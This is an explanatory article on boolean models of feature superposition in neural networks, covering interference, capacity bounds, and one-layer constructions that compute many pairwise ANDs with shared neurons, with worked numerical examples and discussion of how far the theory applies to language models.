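# Boolean computation as a model of how neural networks represent features, and how far it carries over to language models

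## What is a boolean feature, and what does it mean to store it in superposition?

A feature of a neural network is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance whether a text is a question or whether it mentions a dog. A boolean feature is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Large networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features are stored along overlapping directions, which causes some error whenever a later layer reads one of them. Theorists who study what a network can compute under superposition have mostly used boolean features and logic gates such as AND. Features in language models may well come in degrees, so it is an open question how much of the boolean theory holds for them.

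### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In most work on boolean features, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a set of these neurons that share the same input a. Its output is ReLU(Wa + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. A layer's activations are its neurons' outputs on a given input, and with d neurons they form a vector in d-dimensional space.

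Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers carry information between tokens' vectors, while MLP layers work on each vector separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could transform such a space at random, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. So for storage, the number of dimensions matters more than the choice of axes.

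It is harder to settle exactly what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The first definition includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and the second excludes any property a network discovers before people do. They lean towards the third, which they admit is slightly circular.

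The theory assumes that each feature has a direction of its own. The activation vector on an input x is then a weighted sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + f_m(x)φ_m

Here f_k(x) is the value of feature k and φ_k is its feature vector. In an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), one feature's value is the degree to which a text discusses cats. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) restricts every value to 0 or 1, so the activation vector is the sum of the feature vectors of the features that are present. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

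Notation varies between papers in this field. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses d for the number of features and m for the width, while Hänni and colleagues use the letters the other way round. From here on, m is the number of input features, m′ the number of output features, d the number of neurons or dimensions, and s the largest number of features active on any one input.

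### Interference

To recover feature k, we take the dot product of the activations with a read-off vector r_k. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, each can serve as its own read-off vector and the answer is exact. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the feature vectors need not be perpendicular. For example, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap a good deal, but the read-off vector r₁ = (1, −0.75) gives 1 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, so it recovers feature 1 exactly. For exact recovery, each feature's read-off vector must be perpendicular to the other features' vectors.

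This stops working once there are more features than dimensions. To read every feature exactly, the m-by-m table of numbers r_k·φ_j must have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. That ideal table has rank m, but a table built from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, so some entries must be wrong when m is larger than d. The resulting error, in which other active features alter the value read for the wanted one, is called interference.

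Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three features in two dimensions. The feature vectors are 120 degrees apart: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have dot product −0.5. Using each vector as its own read-off vector gives the following.

| Features present | Activation vector | Dot products with φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
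| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are present, the reading for each falls to half its correct value, but a threshold of 0.25 still separates present features from absent ones. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so no method can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

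The threshold works in the two-feature row only because the features are boolean. If feature 1 could take the value 0.5 on its own, its dot product would also be 0.5, and we couldn't tell whether feature 1 was at half strength alone or at full strength alongside feature 2.

Sparsity means that at most s of the m features are active on any one input, which excludes the inputs where too many features are active to be read correctly. Some authors use a probabilistic version in which each feature is active with a small probability p. Shi and colleagues put two boolean features into a single dimension, one at +1 and the other at −1. A pair of ReLUs reads both correctly unless both are present, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. Sharing the dimension then gives an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for storing only one feature and always guessing 0 for the other.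 For p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. The ReLUs are essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though the two are easy to confuse. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. If two perpendicular features each lie along their own neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The features are still perpendicular, so they are not in superposition.

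### How many features fit

A d-dimensional space has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more than d nearly perpendicular ones, which makes superposition worthwhile. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and no two have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value. If at most s boolean features are active, the interference on any reading is at most sμ, so μ = ε/s is enough to keep it within a tolerance ε.

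Garg and colleagues give a short argument for how many directions can have overlaps that small. They fill each vector with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Summing over all pairs of the m vectors, we find that the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2).

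With μ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, ten billion random vectors all stay within the limit with about 98 percent probability. Any five of those features can be present together, because absent features give readings below 0.5 and present ones give readings above 0.6. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of features, so the count grows exponentially with d. Writers on superposition usually attribute this growth to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about preserving distances when projecting into fewer dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions and the same overlap, however, the formula guarantees only about a dozen vectors, fewer than the thousand perpendicular ones that exist.

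The argument also shows that d = O(s² log m) dimensions are enough for a fixed tolerance. Big-O notation means that some unspecified constant times s² log m is enough once m is large. A tilde, as in Õ(√m), means that the expression also omits factors that are powers of log m, which can be large. For a million features, (log₂ m)³ is about 8,000.

Garg and colleagues also prove that this is nearly the best possible. Any linear readout that works for every combination of s active features needs a width of at least order s² log(m/s)/log s, even if the read-off vectors differ from the feature vectors. The same limit applies when the features are boolean and the readout only has to classify each as present or absent. Nonlinear methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, need only about s log(m/s) dimensions.

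The s² comes from requiring that the readout work for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that a linear readout succeed with high probability for any given set of active features, and finds that O(s log m) dimensions suffice. With a million features, ten active at once, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula without added noise gives about 1,500 dimensions, while the construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 26,000. A network that tolerates rare failures can therefore represent the same number of features in far fewer dimensions than the worst-case theory requires.

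### What trained networks store

These bounds apply to directions that a mathematician chooses, and Elhage and colleagues asked whether training finds similar ones. They trained small networks to compress m feature values x into d numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each value was 0 with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so the features were graded rather than boolean. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

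With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was 0 on 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The same network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

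The loss function explains the difference. Representing another feature lowers the loss, but the added interference raises it. In a linear network whose dimensions are full, the reduction never outweighs the increase. With a ReLU at the output, negative interference adds no error on inputs with a single active feature, which is why opposite pairs appear first. In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a positive dot product of about 0.31. A negative bias can remove some of this interference, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present.

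For a network with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much. The network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in the same dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with m equally important features and d dimensions, and describes three regimes. If the network stores at most d features, it doesn't need superposition. If it stores between d and m, it uses superposition but still leaves out some features. If it stores all m, every feature has a direction.

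This is good evidence that gradient training can produce superposition, but weaker evidence about any particular large model, because the experimenters chose the features, made them sparse and trained the network only to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Boolean circuits and the one-neuron AND

A boolean circuit turns m input bits into m′ output bits through layers of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. A NOT gate flips a single bit. In the version Hänni and colleagues use, each gate takes at most two inputs. A circuit is s-sparse on an input if every layer, including the input, has at most s ones.

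One ReLU neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 computes AND exactly:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computing AND exactly requires the nonlinearity. For any linear readout with a constant term, the outputs for inputs 00 and 11 have the same sum as the outputs for 01 and 10. For AND, those sums should be 1 and 0, so a linear readout must be wrong by at least 1/4 on at least one input.

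When its inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the neuron returns the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. For 0.6 and 0.7 it returns 0.3, which is neither their product (0.42) nor the smaller of the two (0.6). For 0.4 and 0.5 it returns 0. Whether this counts as AND depends on what the numbers represent.

### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

A boolean feature stored in superposition reaches the next layer as a number slightly off from 0 or 1. Whether a gate can still use that number depends on the size of the error. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three definitions of what it means to store a feature this way.

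- **Linearly separable:** some read-off vector gives a higher dot product on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it.
- **ε-linear:** some read-off vector, with a constant term allowed, gives a number within ε of the true 0 or 1 on every allowed input.
- **ReLU-linear:** applying a ReLU to the readings of all m features gives a vector whose distance from the true values is below ε on average over inputs.

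The ReLU-linear definition is associated with the toy models. It tolerates large errors on rare inputs, and the ReLU removes negative interference. The three vectors at 120 degrees show how far the definitions can differ. If at most one feature is present at a time, each feature is linearly separable and meets the ReLU-linear definition with no error. Without the ReLU, the worst error of any linear read-off is at least 1/6, even with a constant added.

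The ε-linear definition is the useful one for computation because it bounds the error in a gate's output. If the readings of f₁ and f₂ are each within ε of the truth, their sum u is within 2ε of f₁ + f₂. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so ReLU(u − 1) is within 2ε of the AND. ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) clips u to the range from 0 to 1, which gives the OR to within 2ε. Two neurons are therefore enough for both gates. Errors can double at every step, so ten gates in a row could turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.1, and a deep circuit needs some way to reduce them.

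Linear separability does not guarantee a minimum gap between present and absent. Hänni and colleagues consider inputs from the square where x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1, with feature 1 present when x₁ > 0 and feature 2 present when x₂ > 0. Each coordinate separates its own feature, but no straight line separates the AND of the two, because the points (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) both lack it while their midpoint (0.4, 0.4) has it. An MLP layer cannot make the AND readable as exactly 0 or 1 across the square either. Its output is continuous, so a readout cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the border between absent and present, and it must be wrong by at least a half somewhere near that border.

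Hänni and colleagues go too far in stating that no MLP layer, however wide, makes the AND in this example linearly separable. ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present. Their statement becomes true if feature 2 also counts as present at x₂ = 0. In both versions there is no margin, so the slightest interference in a later layer can flip the answer.

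### Storing and computing

A linear map can store features by placing them on nearly perpendicular directions, and each reading only has to recover one feature's value. Computing a new feature, such as the AND of "is a question" and "mentions a dog", is harder because no single input direction carries its value. The layer has to produce that value from readings that already contain interference. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument shows that there is room to store the result, but it doesn't provide weights that would compute it.

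The obvious method uses one neuron for each new feature. Computing all pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons, which loses the efficiency that superposition offered. Networks can use fewer neurons by letting many ANDs share them, but only up to a point. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer of width d can compute with roughly d² features, up to logarithmic factors, far fewer than the exponential number it can store.

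## Why did the theory start with boolean circuits?

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their small models that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which features don't interfere. This could only be true if networks compute with superposed features as well as storing them, but their 2022 experiments involved very little computation. In 2024 theorists turned to boolean circuits, where they could specify exactly what a network had to compute.

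### Absolute values and quadratic polynomials

Most of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* only had to reproduce their inputs. The exception was a task where the network had to return the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and Elhage and colleagues report that models can put such circuits in superposition. But each output depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine two features. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where some of the later boolean work took place, likewise says that the toy model compresses variables and reads them out again but doesn't compute on them in compressed form.

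In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied combinations of features. Hänni and colleagues describe their model as using a small number of neurons with quadratic activations to approximate polynomials of degree two. Neurons that square their input are well suited to computing products, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and the product of two boolean features is their AND.

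According to Hänni and colleagues, part of the computation in this model happens outside superposition, and neither of the 2022 papers covers computation on inputs that are already superposed. If superposition is common in language models, their deeper layers must compute on such inputs, because their inputs include the outputs of earlier layers. Hänni and colleagues also object that the earlier models need features of declining importance. This objection is too strong for Elhage and colleagues' model, because their two-feature experiment included the case where both features are equally important.

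### Universal AND

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, posed a task that they call universal AND. The input x consists of m boolean features, of which at most s are 1. In the basic version each feature has its own dimension. A single MLP layer with d neurons turns x into activations a(x), and for every pair of features i and j there must be a read-off vector r_ij such that

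|r_ij · a(x) − (x_i AND x_j)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x.

The aim is to make d, the number of activations, as small as possible. An input with five active features turns on only ten of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features. The network doesn't need a separate output neuron for each AND, because a later layer can read the ones it uses directly from the d activations.

The post was a lightly edited set of private notes. By July 2024 Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, together with Lawrence Chan, had expanded the first part into the paper by Hänni and colleagues, which gives formal proofs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, took up the same task and criticised the post for putting only the neurons in superposition and giving each input and output its own dimension. This is fair to the basic version, but the post also treats superposed inputs,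 for a chosen subset of the ANDs. Their other criticism, that accumulating errors confine the method to a single layer, is harder to answer. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had left that problem for later work.

### What boolean features make easier

AND is a natural place to start because the other boolean functions can be built from it. For two features, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y), and x XOR y equals x + y − 2(x AND y). If a layer makes every AND readable with a small error, a linear readout can compute the others. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni extend this to functions of k features, which are weighted sums of ANDs of up to k inputs. The number of terms can grow exponentially with k, which they call a substantial caveat.

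They also argue that many of the features people name are boolean and built from simpler boolean features. In their example, a vision model detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top".

Boolean features also make the correct output unambiguous. When inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the AND of two inputs could be defined as their product, the smaller of the two, or the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. These definitions all agree when both inputs are 0 or 1, so a theorist can prove that a network computes AND without first choosing among them.

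Boolean outputs also make errors easier to judge. If two of 1,000 features are present, one of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs should be 1 and the rest 0. A network that outputs 0 for everything has a total squared error of 1. A network that is off by 0.01 on every output has a total squared error of about 50, although any sensible threshold would recover all the correct answers. The squared error used in the toy models therefore ranks the useless network above the useful one, and the ε criterion reverses that order.

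Small errors matter because later computations add outputs together. A linear readout of the inputs has an error of at least 1/4, which is too large for this. For example, the linear approximations of (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄) and (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₄) are both (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't show which features were paired. When only features 1 and 2 are present, the correct answers are 1 and 0, but the approximation gives 1/2 for both.

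Adler and Shavit give three reasons for the boolean abstraction. It reduces neural computation to a problem that is simple enough to analyse but still contains interference. Computing many boolean functions in parallel resembles how a network processes many features at once. The problem also suits the tools of algorithms and complexity theory, which researchers can use to construct explicit networks and to prove limits on what any network can do.

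The proofs of limits rely on the number of boolean tasks being finite. For example, 1,000 features have 499,500 possible ANDs of two features, so a network whose parameters can be set to compute any one of them needs at least 19 bits of parameters. Computing a longer list of ANDs takes more bits, and the argument works for any architecture or activation function. It doesn't carry over directly to arbitrary functions of real numbers, because there are infinitely many.

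Boolean tasks also connect neural networks to older questions in computer science. One is the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which is roughly that no algorithm can find two boolean vectors with no 1 in common much faster than by comparing every pair. Adler and Shavit point out that the conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute pairwise ANDs of inputs that aren't assumed to be sparse, using even slightly fewer neurons than outputs. This is a reason, beyond convenience, to expect that the theory needs sparsity.

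### Facts as ANDs

Fact recall gives an intuitive reason to think that language models face this problem. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the token "Michael" alone could also refer to Michael Phelps, and "Jordan" alone could be a country. The answer "basketball" depends on the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". One neuron can detect this combination by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise.

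Researchers often assume that MLP layers do this kind of lookup. If a model stores more facts than it has MLP neurons, it has to compute more ANDs than it has neurons, so each fact can't have its own neuron. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the same problem for ANDs with two inputs instead of three.

The analogy is weaker on accuracy. To predict "basketball", a model only has to score it above the alternatives. If "Jordan" and "sport" together raise the score for "basketball" a little even when the text is about the country, the prediction may still be right. So fact recall is a good reason to study many ANDs in parallel, but a weaker reason to require that each one be nearly 0 or 1.

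### The assumptions

The theory makes seven assumptions that a language model might violate.

| Assumption | What the theory requires | What a language model might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Binary values | Every feature is exactly 0 or 1 | Represent degrees, or features with several possible values |
| Sparse activity | At most s features are 1, with s far smaller than m and d, both at the input and after every layer of gates | Keep some features active on a large share of tokens |
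| Equal importance | The same error limit ε applies to every feature | Represent useful features accurately and neglect others |
| Linear read-out | A dot product, plus a constant, gives each feature to within ε | Store some features in a form that only a nonlinear function can read |
| MLP layers only | All the features are in one vector, which fully connected layers process | Use attention to move and mix features between tokens |
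| Worst-case error | The limit ε holds on every input with at most s active features | Make large errors on rare combinations |
| Very large width | The results hold as m and d grow, ignoring constants and often logarithmic factors | Work at a fixed width, where those factors may outweigh the savings |

The theory covers only circuits that stay sparse at every layer, which sparse inputs don't guarantee. If five of 1,000 features are active, a layer of NOT gates turns on the other 995, so the next layer's input is no longer sparse. An unlucky choice of XORs can also give a dense output. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni acknowledge that negation is in tension with sparsity, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

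The worst-case condition is demanding because the error limit applies to every possible input, and with 1,000 features there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five active ones. A language model is trained to reduce its average error on text, where most of these combinations may never occur. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues relax the condition to allow failures on a negligible fraction of inputs.

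The formal results of Hänni and colleagues cover only MLP layers, though the post also discusses attention. In the basketball example, "Michael" and "Jordan" belong to different tokens, so attention has to bring them together before an MLP neuron can compute their AND. An attention layer typically takes a weighted average over several tokens. If 60 percent of the weight falls on a token that has a feature and the rest on tokens without it, the feature's value after averaging is 0.6. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni note that such mixing could undermine the assumptions that features are binary and sparse.

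They expect that real networks would have to differ from their constructions in important ways to keep errors low at finite width. Their rough calculations gave high interference for layers of a few hundred neurons. They hope that trained networks find similar methods with better constants.

Which results still hold when an assumption is dropped depends on the kind of assumption. Equal importance and worst-case error set requirements for the network, so a construction that meets them also works when some features matter less or occasional failures are acceptable. A proof that no smaller network exists might then fail, because the task is easier. Binary values and sparsity restrict the inputs. Without them, a construction may break on graded or dense inputs, but an impossibility proof still holds if the wider set of inputs includes the sparse boolean ones.

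### Boolean or continuous?

The theory's developers were cautious about its scope. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to binary features as their first limitation, because continuous features, or features with more than two values, may be common in real networks. They add that their view of neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni expect boolean computation to explain only part of what a network does, and acknowledge that most computations may be continuous. They also leave open whether superposition correctly describes a transformer's activations.

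They name induction heads and circuits that detect bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) as likely boolean cases. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Smith" followed "Will" earlier in the text and "Will" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Smith". In boolean terms, it attends to an earlier token with the feature "comes after Will" when the current token has the feature "is Will".

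Boolean circuits are a less natural description of modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A network can represent each hour as an angle and add two hours by adding their angles, which amounts to multiplying complex numbers. A list of 144 ANDs, one for each ordered pair of hours, would give the same answers but leave out the structure that makes the method work for every pair at once.

In the comments under the post, one reader guessed that most computations are closer to continuous than to boolean, and doubted that bigram circuits or induction heads occur cleanly in language models. Induction heads show a wide variety of other behaviour, and even on repeated patterns they often seem to rely on heuristics that take meaning into account. The reader proposed extending the theory to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, and the authors agreed that this was worth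 pursuing. The reader had not examined either circuit in detail in real models, and the authors offered no measurements for their examples.

Adler and Shavit are more hopeful, and suggest that boolean logic may be a building block of more complex computations, for example in computer vision, where networks must detect specific combinations of features arranged in a hierarchy. This is compatible with graded features if later layers only use whether a value is above some threshold. A circuit that flags any text about cats can treat feature values of 0.7 and 0.9 alike, so a boolean description of it loses little. But if a later layer's computation depends on how much of the text is about cats, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 matters, and a boolean gate would discard it.

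## How can one layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, poses a task called Universal AND. One layer must make every pairwise AND of m features readable to within ε on every input where at most s features are active. In the basic version, each feature has its own input dimension, so the only shortage is of neurons.

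Using one neuron per pair of features takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features, or 499,500 for 1,000. On an input with five active features, all but ten of these neurons output 0. A layer can use fewer neurons by having each one help compute the ANDs of many pairs, because few of those pairs will be active on the same input.

This comparison counts only neurons, not read-off vectors. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats the readout as a stand-in for more realistic settings, such as later layers using many of the ANDs, or a researcher fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, to a network's activations.

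### Sharing neurons at random

Hänni and colleagues randomly set the weight from each feature to each neuron to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and they give every neuron a bias of −1. If c of the features connected to a neuron are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(c − 1), which is 0 when at most one is active, 1 when two are, and 2 when three are.

A single neuron of this kind detects that at least two of its features are active, but not which ones. With 1,000 features and p = 0.05, a neuron is connected to about 50 features, and any of their 1,225 pairs will turn it on. To find out whether features k and l are both active, we look at all the neurons connected to both. All of these neurons are on if k and l are active, while a different active pair turns on only the few that are also connected to that pair.

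The read-off vector for the pair therefore averages the outputs of the neurons that read both features. Each neuron in this group has an entry of 1 divided by the group's size, and every other neuron has an entry of 0. On average the group has dp² neurons, of which dp³ also read any given third feature. So a third feature affects about a fraction p of the group, and a small p keeps interference low. But p can't be too small, because a pair has no read-off vector if no neuron reads both features.

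### The error in each case

Suppose exactly s features are active. The error in the reading for k and l depends on how many of those two features are active.

| Active members of the pair | Output of a neuron that reads both | Average reading | With p = 0.05 and s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1, plus the number of other active features it reads | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1.15 |
| One | The number of other active features it reads | (s − 1)p | 0.20 |
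| Neither | One less than the number of active features it reads, or 0 | about s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0.02 |

The error is largest in the middle row, where one member of the pair is active. That member cancels the bias in every neuron of the group, so each other active feature that a neuron reads adds directly to its output. When neither member is active, a neuron outputs zero unless it reads at least two other active features, so the error depends on p². All the errors are positive, so the reading never falls below 1 when both members are active.

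Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d and bound the last two rows by terms of order s²p and s³p². These bounds are somewhat looser than the averages in the table because they multiply the number of wrongly active neurons by the largest output any of them could have. For fixed s, the paper gives the overall error as O(log⁴m/√d), so a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough for error ε. The bounds for the separate cases are tighter and would allow a width of order log⁴m/ε². Either way, the width grows only as a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m².

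The argument uses random weights, but the theorem is about a fixed layer that works on every allowed input. The chance that a random layer fails on a given input shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m, and for fixed s there are at most about mˢ inputs. For large m, the chances of failure added over all inputs therefore total less than 1, so at least one choice of weights works on every input.

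### A thousand features and ten thousand neurons

With m = 1,000, d = 10,000 and p = 0.05, the layer has a fiftieth of the neurons that the naive solution needs, but ten times as many neurons as input features. About 25 neurons take input from both features in any given pair, and about 1.25 take input from all three in any given triple. When one member of a pair is active, each active feature outside the pair therefore adds about 0.05 to the reading.

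These are averages, and chance has a large effect at this size. The number of neurons per pair has a standard deviation of 5. Among 499,500 pairs, about 110 get fewer than ten neurons, and the pair with the fewest usually gets five or six. The number per triple varies even more relative to its average. For a pair with exactly 25 neurons, a given third feature connects to none of them 28 percent of the time. It connects to five or more 0.7 percent of the time, which adds at least 0.2 to the reading.

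On a random input with five active features, ten ANDs are true and 4,975 pairs have exactly one active feature. If a later layer counts any reading of 0.5 or more as a true AND, it will find the ten true ones and about fifteen false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes nearly all the false ones and loses none of the true ones, because the reading for a true AND is never below 1.

Some inputs still make this layer give a wrong result. For a typical pair with 25 neurons, about seven of the other 998 features each reach at least five of those neurons. If one member of the pair is active together with four of those seven, the pair's reading is at least 0.8 when it should be 0. The layer therefore does not meet the definition of universal AND for ε = 0.5, although it is useful on almost all inputs.

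Meeting the definition takes a much wider layer. Suppose p stays at 0.05 and at most five features are active. We can add up the chances of failure over all pairs and all sets of four other active features. This shows that about 108,000 neurons are enough to keep every reading within 0.5 of the truth with 99 percent probability. The naive solution needs less than five times as many neurons as this layer, compared with fifty times as many as the layer that tolerates rare failures.

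### When the prescribed p makes sense

The log² factor in the formula for p is meant to prevent this kind of bad luck. It gives each pair about log⁴m neurons, enough to keep every pair's count close to its average as m grows. For a million features, log⁴m is about 36,400, using natural logarithms. If the layer has fewer neurons than that, it can't supply enough for each pair, and the formula gives a p greater than 1, which isn't a valid probability.

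For 1,000 features, the formula gives a valid probability only from about 2,300 neurons, and it isn't useful at that size. Even at d = 10,000, p is 0.48, so each neuron reads almost half of the features and each further active feature adds about 0.48 to the reading. Getting p down to 0.05 takes about 911,000 neurons, more than the 499,500 of the naive solution. The construction does better against the naive solution as m grows. With a million features, p reaches 0.05 at about 14.6 million neurons, while the naive solution needs 500 billion.

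Much of this inefficiency comes from the formula rather than from sharing neurons. If p stays at 0.05, again with five active features and ε = 0.5, the required width rises only from 108,000 neurons for 1,000 features to about 214,000 for a million. In general, if p is set to about ε/2s, a width of order s³ log m/ε³ is enough. So the basic version of universal AND can save many neurons at realistic widths, provided that every feature has its own input dimension. A million features would then need a million input dimensions, far more than a language model has.

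### Does this layer compute pairs?

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni consider an objection to calling this computation in superposition. Each neuron computes its own function, which gives whether at least two features on its list are active and by how many the count exceeds one. One could therefore describe the layer as computing 10,000 such functions with 10,000 neurons, without superposition.

The neuron-by-neuron description is also shorter. In the example, writing down which 50 or so features each neuron reads takes about 2.9 million bits, while listing the 25 or so neurons for each of the 499,500 pairs separately takes about 124 million bits. A pair-by-pair description could be shorter than that, because the lists for different pairs overlap in a regular way and can be compressed.

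Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni accept the objection for some networks. If the features on each neuron's list formed a natural family, and later layers used the count itself, there would be little reason to talk about pairs. They think pairs are the better description when the lists look arbitrary and later layers read particular ANDs. This seems right, but it means that what a layer computes depends on what the rest of the network reads from it as well as on the layer's own weights.

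### Inputs that are already in superposition

When features share input dimensions, each neuron has to read them through their feature vectors. Hänni and colleagues keep the same random lists and make each neuron's weight vector the sum of the feature vectors on its list. Because of interference, an active feature that isn't on a neuron's list still slightly changes the neuron's total.

This effect limits how many features the layer can handle. Suppose that m features share d dimensions and the layer has d neurons. Each neuron reads about pm features, and an input with s active features produces noise with a standard deviation of about √(pms/d). If p is close to 1/√d, the noise stays small only while m is well below d^(3/2), so the layer needs a width of about m^(2/3).

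The paper by Hänni and colleagues is inconsistent about this figure. The abstract gives m^(2/3), the theorem for superposed inputs gives √m/ε², and a later corollary allows m to be any fixed power of d. The noise calculation supports m^(2/3). Reaching √m would require letting individual neurons fire wrongly and averaging over much larger groups. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni suggest in a footnote to their post that this might work, but they don't prove it. The corollary uses a different construction, in which every neuron responds to every feature.

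At moderate widths, the sparse construction gains nothing from superposed inputs. With d = 10,000, p = 0.05 and five active features, 10,000 features in random directions already produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each neuron, although that many features would fit along perpendicular directions with no noise. Averaging doesn't remove all of this noise, because a neuron with exactly one active feature on its list has a total of 0 before noise, and the ReLU passes on only the positive half. This raises the average output by about 0.4 standard deviations of the noise.

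A smaller p reduces the noise but leaves fewer neurons for each pair. If we want about 25 neurons per pair and noise of at most 0.25, again with five active features, the layer can handle more features than dimensions only when d exceeds 160,000. The large savings possible with a fixed p disappear here too, because the noise grows with m/d, so the features can't outnumber the dimensions by much.

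Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni avoid the problem by computing only chosen ANDs. They assign each wanted pair its own random group of about log⁴d neurons, where d is the number of input dimensions, and connect both of its features to that group, so features connect only to neurons assigned to some wanted pair. A layer can then compute roughly d² chosen ANDs, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when m is larger than any power of d. Circuits with several layers need to select pairs because computing every AND would roughly square the number of features at each layer.

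### ANDs of many features and shallow circuits

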